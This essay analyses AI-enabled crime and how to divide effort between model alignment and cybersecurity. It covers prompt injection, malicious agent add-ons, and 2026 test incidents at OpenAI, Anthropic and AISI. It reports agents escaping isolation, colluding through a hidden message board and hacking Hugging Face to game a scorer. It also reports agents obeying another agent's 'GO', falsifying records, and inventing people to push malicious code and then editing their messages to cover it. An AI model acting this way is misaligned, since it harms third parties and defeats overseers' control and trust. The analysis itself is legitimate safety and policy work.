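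However, such an agent can do only what it can plan in advance. If the secretary says "sort out whatever Anna needs", the right steps depend on what Anna wrote, which the planning model can't read. The agent could ask the secretary to approve each step, but if she has to approve forty a day, she will soon stop reading them. Every design of this kind gives up some of the convenience that made people want an agent.

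Prompt injection resembles the argument that a chatbot lacks the context to recognise a fraudulent email. Here the model lacks information about who wrote a particular piece of text. The program around the model usually has that information, since it fetched the email, but discards it when it mixes all the text together. A change in design can therefore help a great deal with prompt injection. No design would let a chatbot determine who its user really is, such as whether they are a timber merchant, because that fact lies outside the system.

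Either kind of defence could stop a given attack that uses planted text, but only limits on the agent's powers work regardless of how the attacker words his email. Training is still useful when an agent's job is to act on what strangers write, such as deciding whether to refund a customer. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model. He also suggests recording failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries before one works.

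### Add-ons that people install themselves

Some criminals hide malware in add-ons that people install for their AI agents. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people can run on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that the security company Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills disguised as useful tools. Some installed software that steals information, and others used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency.

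A skill can contain both program code and written instructions for the model, and the code can use any permissions the owner has given the agent. A better-behaved model might refuse a suspicious instruction, but it may have no control over the code. CaMeL's division of labour wouldn't help much either, because the owner has told the agent to trust the skill. Malicious phone apps pose the same problem, and the same remedies apply: checking add-ons before listing them, limiting what each one can access and removing bad ones quickly. Better security would prevent most of these attacks, while alignment would contribute little.

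The figure of 575 is a count of skills, not victims, and Acronis sells security software. But the danger doesn't depend on the exact number. In a University of Edinburgh announcement, Ben Collier, who worked on the study of criminal forums, shared his co-author Thomas's worry about badly secured AI systems and thought criminals could attack them "with little effort or skill".

That warning matters because the forum study found that AI did little for beginners. A criminal who hijacks someone else's agent doesn't need to run a model, pay for one or find a jailbreak. The AI provider's account monitoring is also less likely to catch him, since the requests come from an honest customer's account. Safeguards designed to detect criminal customers are therefore poorly suited to stopping this crime.

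### Tests that reached real companies

Other agents have attacked without an outsider planting anything. OpenAI treats this and criminals' use of its models as separate routes to serious harm, and plans safeguards for each. Three organisations disclosed cases from the spring and summer of 2026. All three were testing how well AI models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

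| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July | From April | 25 to 28 July |
| How the agents reached the internet | They exploited previously unknown flaws | A misunderstanding left the connection open | AISI had allowed it |
| What they attacked | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Three organisations | An open-source project and people connected with it |
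| How the tester found out | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | A review of old tests, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about unusual data transfers |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures nine days apart. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases did not establish an industry pattern, but said they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI then reported a third case, and in September the press reported hacks by systems from Google and Meta.

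### Seven hundred agents and a test score

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to be there. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in practice software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some may have had no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

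OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined.

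Stuck agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

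In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that "the AI didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August investigation makes the first claim hard to maintain. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because the research into cheating might be useful, and because they generally tended to help other agents. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to the goal.

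### Isolation failed, and so did the agents

On one reading, this was a security failure. OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call connected it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI found that they had taken control of an internal service. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests two days later, while the leaders handling the incident still didn't realise how important the message board was.

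Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also had software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with a tool it already had, without changing the agents' behaviour.

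Hugging Face's own defences were also part of the problem. The agents combined login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet with previously unknown flaws. Users could have protected their credentials, but it would be unfair to expect a company to repair a flaw before anyone has found it.

The other reading starts from the fact that isolation matters only if the agents try to get out. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. This makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, including cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating became more common over a training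 run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

The agents also hadn't learned to stop and report the problem when a task was impossible. They rarely gave up, and the ones that used the most reasoning tended to cause the most trouble. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is alignment work in the strict sense, and it addresses a cause that firewalls would not remove.

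Some agents did refuse. One noted that other agents had got into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Others argued against particular tactics. So at least some agents had a choice, although only a small minority refused once the attack had started.

In one episode, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although nobody had given the second agent authority to approve an attack. The first agent had taken an order from text it happened to read, which is the same weakness that prompt injection exploits, as with the choir secretary's email. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust such instructions.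 A rule built into the surrounding program that messages from other agents carry no authority might be more reliable.

The measure with the biggest reported effect was running the model inside the ordinary ChatGPT program, with ChatGPT's background instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that this setup could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. The measure doesn't fit neatly into either alignment or cybersecurity, because it required neither retraining the model nor strengthening the barriers around it. The result is encouraging, but it's unclear how often the drop occurs, and OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Even a hundredfold drop doesn't ensure safety, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one that gets out can tell the others how.

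In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right. Either better monitoring or better behaviour by the agents would probably have prevented this break-in, but one can't substitute for the other. When hundreds of agents cooperate to get out, the security controls have to withstand a sustained attack, and every improvement in the agents' behaviour makes them easier for engineers to contain.

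Monitoring has its own weakness, since an agent might tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the final logs used by its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but a false record also misleads people who read it.

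The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, focused on one week in July and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in training therefore still depends mostly on its own account. The researchers accepted no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal.

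### Models that thought it was a game

Anthropic's case looks much more like a simple mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had got into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but a large AI company runs so many tests that even this low rate is a concern.

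In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. It was also told that there was no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Claude therefore had a reason to think the real systems it came across were part of the exercise.

The three models differed in what they did when signs appeared that the targets were real:

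- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the fictional one. It got into a database and could reach several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged.
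- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Later it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models did what the test asked while holding a false belief. That is fair for much of what happened. On the security side, somebody should have checked that the connection was closed, which would have been easy. The victims could also have protected themselves better. Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

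But the false belief doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. It doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5 either. Anthropic concedes that how far that model went fell short of ideal behaviour. It had even tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open the account it needed. A human tester in that position would probably have asked whether this was still part of the exercise.

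Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but rightly warns against relying on this as evidence that newer models behave better. Each model faced a different situation, and the newest still broke into a company before it stopped.

### Nineteen actions nobody approved

In the British case, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents never broke out of the environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

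In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

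Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The difference suggests that the set-up alone didn't cause the trouble. The comparison is rough, though, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI accepts this as a possible cause. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

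Both remedies were available here too. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. A better-behaved agent would not have invented people to deceive a volunteer. It seems reasonable to expect that of an agent without a specific instruction, as we would of a new employee.

### The same test, a different model

Accidents are hard to compare because the tasks, models and mistakes all differ, but a simulation can change only the model and keep the surroundings constant. On 28 September, AISI published a simulation of supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the real target uses. GPT-6 Astra carried out these simulated attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

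This suggests that the model itself is a cause, not just the safeguards around it. But Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may succeed in attacks where the older model would have tried and failed. The difference may reflect a mix of inclination and skill. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

The result is awkward for OpenAI, which reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Socket, a security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the less flattering results. Those results did appear in the accompanying system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Citing the card, Socket reports that Astra created fake identities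 in the simulation, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it.

Both findings can be true, because an agent may be careful with somebody's calendar and reckless in a hacking contest, where the goal is to attack. In a 9 September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges more generally that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

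This is a serious limitation for a company deciding whether to rely on an agent's good behaviour. The company can test the agent on its planned work, but the trouble in these cases began with something unexpected, such as an impossible task or an open connection, and nobody can test for every surprise. Limits on what the agent can reach don't require anyone to predict the surprise, but someone must set them up correctly, which OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do.

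The simulation also shows why relying on limits alone is risky. If newer models are more skilled and no less inclined to go out of bounds, the same limits become less adequate with each release. The developer then has to strengthen the limits, improve the model's behaviour, or preferably do both before running the next model, without yet knowing exactly what that model can do.

### Whether it is a crime if nobody meant it

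The break-in at Hugging Face would plainly have been a crime if a person had carried it out. It is doubtful whether it was one when no person intended it, because hacking laws generally depend on what the accused meant to do. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the accused intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

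An AI agent is not a person in law, so a court can't convict it. The staff who ran OpenAI's tests wanted the agents to attack practice software, and nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning included the words "arguably unauthorized", which a prosecutor could use as evidence of guilty knowledge if they appeared in a human hacker's notes. The staff, whom a prosecutor could charge, apparently had no such knowledge.

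When someone hijacks an agent, by contrast, there is a human culprit, and the difficulty is finding him. Someone who plants an order in an email so that an agent will send him private data intends the theft and uses the agent as his tool. Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through an unwitting helper, such as a child sent into a shop to take something. The same goes for whoever wrote the malicious OpenClaw skills.

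Some cases fall between the two, where a person wants the result and avoids asking how the agent will get it. A shop owner who tells an agent to obtain a rival's customer list "whatever it takes" hasn't ordered a break-in. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more people cheated when they could set a vague goal, which suggests that such cases could become common. A court might infer intent from the owner's instructions, or from what she did when the list arrived. That would be much harder if she had given the agent a general goal, such as increasing sales, and never looked at its methods.

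Some offences require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. That could in principle cover a developer who runs a dangerous test after clear warnings. But British law on reckless interference with computers still requires the accused to know that the act was unauthorised, so the original problem remains. Knowledge in a large company is also spread among many people, so it may be impossible to find one person who both understood the danger and decided to go ahead. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the incident in July had not grasped its importance.

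The proposal for law-following AI would avoid part of this problem by giving agents themselves a duty to obey the law. Even without such a law, a company harmed by an agent may be able to sue the developer for negligence, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended harm. The company would usually have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the danger, and each new disclosure makes that easier to prove. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced what its own agents had done. AISI has since acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models became more capable.

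## How to divide money and legal duties

A developer that might have to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to spend money preventing them. Nobody has good measurements of the figures that determine how much it should spend, or whether the same money would prevent more crime if it went to defending the companies under attack. A simple model can at least show which figures matter most.

### Ten thousand attempted break-ins

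The expected loss from a crime is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss per success. For example, if criminals used one popular AI agent to attempt 10,000 break-ins a year, 1% succeeded, and each success cost the victim £20,000, victims would lose £2 million a year. These numbers are invented.

Now the AI provider adds safeguards that refuse 80% of the attempts. A quarter of the refused criminals give up, and the other three-quarters switch to another model that is 60% as effective. The attempts the safeguards miss still cause 20% of the original loss, and the criminals who switch cause another 36% (80% × 75% × 60%). The total loss falls by 44%, to £1.12 million.

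Alternatively, the potential victims could install a security control, such as a second login check, that blocks 90% of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed. If half of them install it, the loss falls by 45%, to £1.10 million.

With both measures in place, 56% × 55% of the original loss remains, or about £0.62 million. Each measure then adds less than it would have achieved alone:

| Measure | Saving on its own | Extra saving once the other is in place |
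|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | £880,000 | £484,000 |
| Security control | £900,000 | £504,000 |

The second measure saves less because the first already prevents some of the same break-ins. If each cost £600,000 a year, either would be worth buying alone, but adding the second would cost more than it saved. Each camp could therefore honestly calculate that its own measure was worth buying, as long as it ignored the other one.

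### What decides the ranking

In symbols, safeguards cut the loss by *r*(1 − *se*), where *r* is the share of attempts they refuse, *s* is the share of refused criminals who switch, and *e* is how effective the substitute is compared with the original. The control cuts the loss by *bc*, where *b* is the share of break-ins it blocks and *c* is its coverage. Changing one number at a time is enough to put either measure well ahead:

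| What changes | Safeguards cut the loss by | The control cuts the loss by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 45% |
| Only half of the refused criminals switch | 56% | 45% |
| The substitute is as good as the original | 20% | 45% |
| Only 30% of firms install the control | 44% | 27% |
| 80% of firms install the control | 44% | 72% |

Even if AI models refused every criminal request, they would prevent no harm if all the criminals switched to equally good substitutes. Scammers already have good substitutes for writing emails, but the best hacking models are still months ahead of the open ones, so the value of refusals may differ by crime. The use of security measures also varies. About half of the business accounts in Microsoft's 2022 data had a second login check, but far fewer organisations install software updates within days.

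Criminals can also switch victims. If half of the break-ins that the control prevents happen at unprotected firms instead, the control cuts the total loss by 22.5%, not 45%. This is a real danger when criminals choose targets one by one, but a smaller one when their agents already try every firm they can find, because there are no new targets left.

Multiplying the two effects assumes that each measure works equally well with or without the other. If safeguards and login checks both mainly stop beginners, the two together will leave more than £0.62 million.

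When deciding where to spend the next pound, small improvements are more relevant than totals. Starting from either measure alone, covering another tenth of the firms would save a further £180,000, and refusing another tenth of the attempts would save £110,000. But the last firms to install a control are probably the hardest to persuade, and the model doesn't include the cost of persuading them or of refusing honest users. It also measures everything in money, so it is a poor guide to crimes such as fake nude pictures, where most of the harm isn't financial.

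In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built more detailed models of this kind for nine types of attack. The models separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, and give every step of an attack its own chance of success. For one type of attack, nine security experts estimated how much AI would change each number, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale.

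In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the expected loss. No single factor explained most of the increase, since AI seemed to help with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes it harder to estimate the value of safeguards, because they work partly by discouraging attempts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

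*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a term for how a developer releases a model, since the same model can cause more harm if more people can get it. It suggests that a mature version would draw on incident records, tests on simulated networks and audited measurements of safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would keep updating their estimate after release, so that a developer could respond quickly if its safeguards became easier to evade.

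### When somebody else pays for the damage

Even a company that knew all these numbers might spend too little, because it may not bear the loss. Ross Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), using the example of cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

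Anderson and Moore say this was one of the observations that first drew interest to the economics of information security. The observation suggests that the size of a security budget can matter less than whether whoever controls it has a reason to spend it well.

A related problem arises when criminals take over one person's computer to attack somebody else. Anderson thought that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protected him, but not even $1 for software that stopped criminals from using his machine against Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the networks from which such attacks came. The networks could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription.

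The timber merchant whose mailbox a criminal uses to send a false invoice is in much the same position as that computer owner. If the building firm bears the loss, the merchant has too little reason to pay for a better login. But an AI provider whose model is used to rob a stranger doesn't usually pay for the damage either. The same argument therefore explains why both sides underinvest, and it gives a government no reason to push one harder than the other.

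### How much a firm would spend on its own

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, worked out in 2002 how much a firm should spend to protect its own information. They start with the firm's expected loss: the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the damage it would do. Extra spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each pound helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when another pound of spending would save less than a pound of expected loss.

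*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates Gordon and Loeb's best-known result. For the two types of formula they used to link spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount for a firm to add to its existing protection never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, summarises the lesson as spending only a small fraction of the expected loss.

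If the 10,000 invented attempts each hit a different firm, every firm has an expected loss of £200 a year. Under the Gordon–Loeb rule, each should spend no more than £74 on extra protection. Such a low limit helps explain why a small firm may reasonably ignore good advice. It is also a reason to make basic defences free or switch them on by default.

If each break-in also costs the firm's customers £60,000, the total expected loss is £800 per firm and the ceiling rises to £294. The firm will still act as if the ceiling were £74 unless a law, an insurer or a large customer makes it account for its customers' losses. This gap is the best economic argument for subsidising or requiring security at small firms.

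Gordon and Loeb's ceiling may also be too low, because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides rationally how much to invest in the attack. Against such an attacker, a firm may sensibly spend up to the whole amount it could lose, and the Gordon–Loeb answer is too small across a wide range of conditions. AI agents make this objection more important. If attacks become cheaper, attackers can target firms that weren't worth attacking before, and a budget based on last year's attacks will be out of date.

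### Duties for whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

If people underinvest because others bear the loss, a government can change who bears it. An old principle in the economics of law is to assign the loss to the "least cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For example, a manufacturer can give every camera its own password for almost nothing, whereas millions of buyers would each have to learn to change a default one. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of consumer devices that share one default password.

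In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle to support their proposal that anyone who hosts a model should monitor and report misuse. It fits hosts well because they can see what their customers ask. But which party can prevent a crime most cheaply depends on the crime. For fake nudes it is probably the AI provider, but for false invoices it may be a bank, which can see that an account is new or that other customers have complained about it.

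It is hard to find out who can prevent a crime at the lowest cost. AI companies know what their safeguards cost and how many honest customers they turn away, but they have little reason to share figures that might bring them new legal duties. The party with the lowest cost may also be unable to pay. A volunteer who maintains a free program might be the best person to repair it, but would probably stop maintaining it if the law required repairs. In such cases it makes more sense to pay for the repair than to require it.

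Putting the whole duty on one party can also make the others careless. In the invented example, a second measure still saved roughly half a million pounds, but the party able to provide it would have no incentive to do so if the law held only the other side responsible. Britain's rule for payment fraud splits reimbursement between the sending and receiving banks. This is a reasonable compromise because each bank can stop a different part of the fraud.

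Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that because AI developers profit from beneficial uses of their models, they should bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society. They wrote in 2024 that no legal tool existed to enforce this. One such tool could be a levy on large AI companies to fund software repairs and login protection. A government could then accept the moral argument and still spend the money on securing systems first.

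### Spending the money on police instead

Arrests reduce the number of attempts, the first number in the model, and a criminal in prison can't switch to another AI model or look for a weaker victim. If police caught a gang responsible for 30% of the invented break-ins, and nobody took its place, victims would save £600,000 without any new safeguards or login checks.

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues concluded that societies should perhaps spend less on antivirus software and firewalls, and certainly "an awful lot more" on catching the criminals. Britain's Ministry of Defence requested the study because many people doubted a report that put the country's losses at £27 billion a year. The team sorted costs into criminals' earnings, victims' losses, wider losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence.

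In 2010, a single network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam. Even if only a third of that spending was due to this network, defenders spent over 120 times as much on stopping it as its owners made.

The team estimated that the world spent around $400 million a year on law enforcement against cybercrime, compared with $3.4 billion on antivirus software and $10 billion on firms' general defences. They warned that the last figure was probably right only to an order of magnitude. They also thought that inflated counts of attackers had misled some police forces into believing the problem was too large to tackle, when a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

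The team repeated the study in 2019 and reached much the same conclusion. The post announcing the results, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), adds that surveys in several countries had confirmed an earlier guess that about half of all crime was now online. One of the researchers, Clayton (2020), compares the 10 cents per person lost to purely online crimes with the roughly $100 per person spent on defence. The 2012 paper's estimates are less extreme but also show people spending far more on protection and cleaning up than criminals earn.

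Losses may be low because the defences work, so this contrast doesn't prove that defence spending is wasteful. Showing that money should move to the police would require knowing how much losses would rise if firms spent a little less on defence, and how much they would fall if detectives had a little more money. The figures are also old, and the 2012 ones predate most modern ransomware.

AI strengthens the case for policing in one respect. When one person with a few hundred agents can break into hundreds of organisations, a single arrest can prevent a great deal of crime. Police in Seoul arrested only seven people for thefts from about 90 organisations. But AI may also make an arrested hacker easier to replace, because his successor needs less skill. Many attackers live in countries that won't hand them over, a problem Anderson and colleagues had already described with Russian spammers. There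 may also be nobody to arrest when an AI agent breaks in unprompted.

### What the law asks of AI developers

Lawmakers have started to impose duties on AI developers, but these duties mostly concern disasters. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the risks that companies should assess. The Act exempts open models from some other requirements, but not from these duties.

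California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they keep unreleased models from being stolen. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York has passed a similar law.

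A $48,000 invoice fraud falls far below these thresholds. Thousands of small frauds could add up to $1 billion, but California's definition concerns a single incident. These laws may still reduce ordinary crime indirectly, since a developer that builds monitoring to catch a major cyberattack can also use it against petty criminals. But they don't require a provider to look for romance scammers, the kind of duty Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for hosts would create.

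The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. It also found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Someone also has to check whether companies comply, and who pays for the check can affect how strict it is. Anderson described how governments once tested the security of products they intended to rely on. Under later schemes, the seller paid a commercial laboratory to do the testing, which gave the seller a reason to choose the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. A law that lets AI companies pick and pay their own auditors could likewise lead them to choose lenient ones, unless auditors risk losing their licence for being lenient.

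### What the law asks of everyone else

The EU also has two broad security laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Since September 2026 they have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Volunteers who write free software without selling it are exempt, which avoids a legal burden on people already struggling with bug reports.

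The other law, NIS2, covers operators of important services such as power, transport and healthcare. They must manage security risks with measures that include backups, prompt handling of flaws and, where appropriate, a second login check. They must also warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours. NIS2 exempts most firms with fewer than 50 employees, which spares them paperwork but leaves out the firms that often lack basic defences.

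In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. This is useful, but the victim has to find the image first, and by then other people may have copied it.

Together, the European laws place duties on AI developers, software makers and operators. This is sensible if each can prevent something the others can't. But it also means that the laws don't indicate whether alignment or cybersecurity should come first.

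### Research priorities without prices

Official research agendas don't provide a ranking either. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. For cyber misuse, the consensus they published in July includes work on both sides:

- better predictions of how attackers will use AI, and harder tests of what models can do
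- AI tools that favour defenders, and faster repairs, including in critical infrastructure
- monitoring of groups of agents, to detect coordinated attacks
- tests of open models after someone has deliberately retrained them for harm
- shared reporting of serious incidents

The group's biggest change from the previous year was to make "societal resilience", or preparing society for failures and misuse, a main area of research. It did so because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. It considered resilience essential for open models in particular, a view close to Rescorla's. But it did not recommend moving money away from safeguards, and its members disagreed about how to rank the items on their list.

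They also pointed out that AI researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. For fake nudes and child abuse material, they thought the science was fairly mature and the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt it. More research money would do little to change that, but a legal duty might help a lot.

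Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

No public budget figures seem to allow a fair comparison between the two sides. AI companies don't report what they spend on keeping criminals from using their models separately from their other safety spending. Cybersecurity spending is also hard to isolate because, as Anderson and colleagues noted, the people who run a firm's computers mostly do work other than security. Even with reliable totals for both, a government wouldn't know what an extra pound would achieve on either side. It would need to know what it costs to bring one more firm under a working login check, and what it costs a provider to stop one more criminal who doesn't then go elsewhere.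 The kind of randomised trial that would properly test Cyber Essentials could also measure the first cost.
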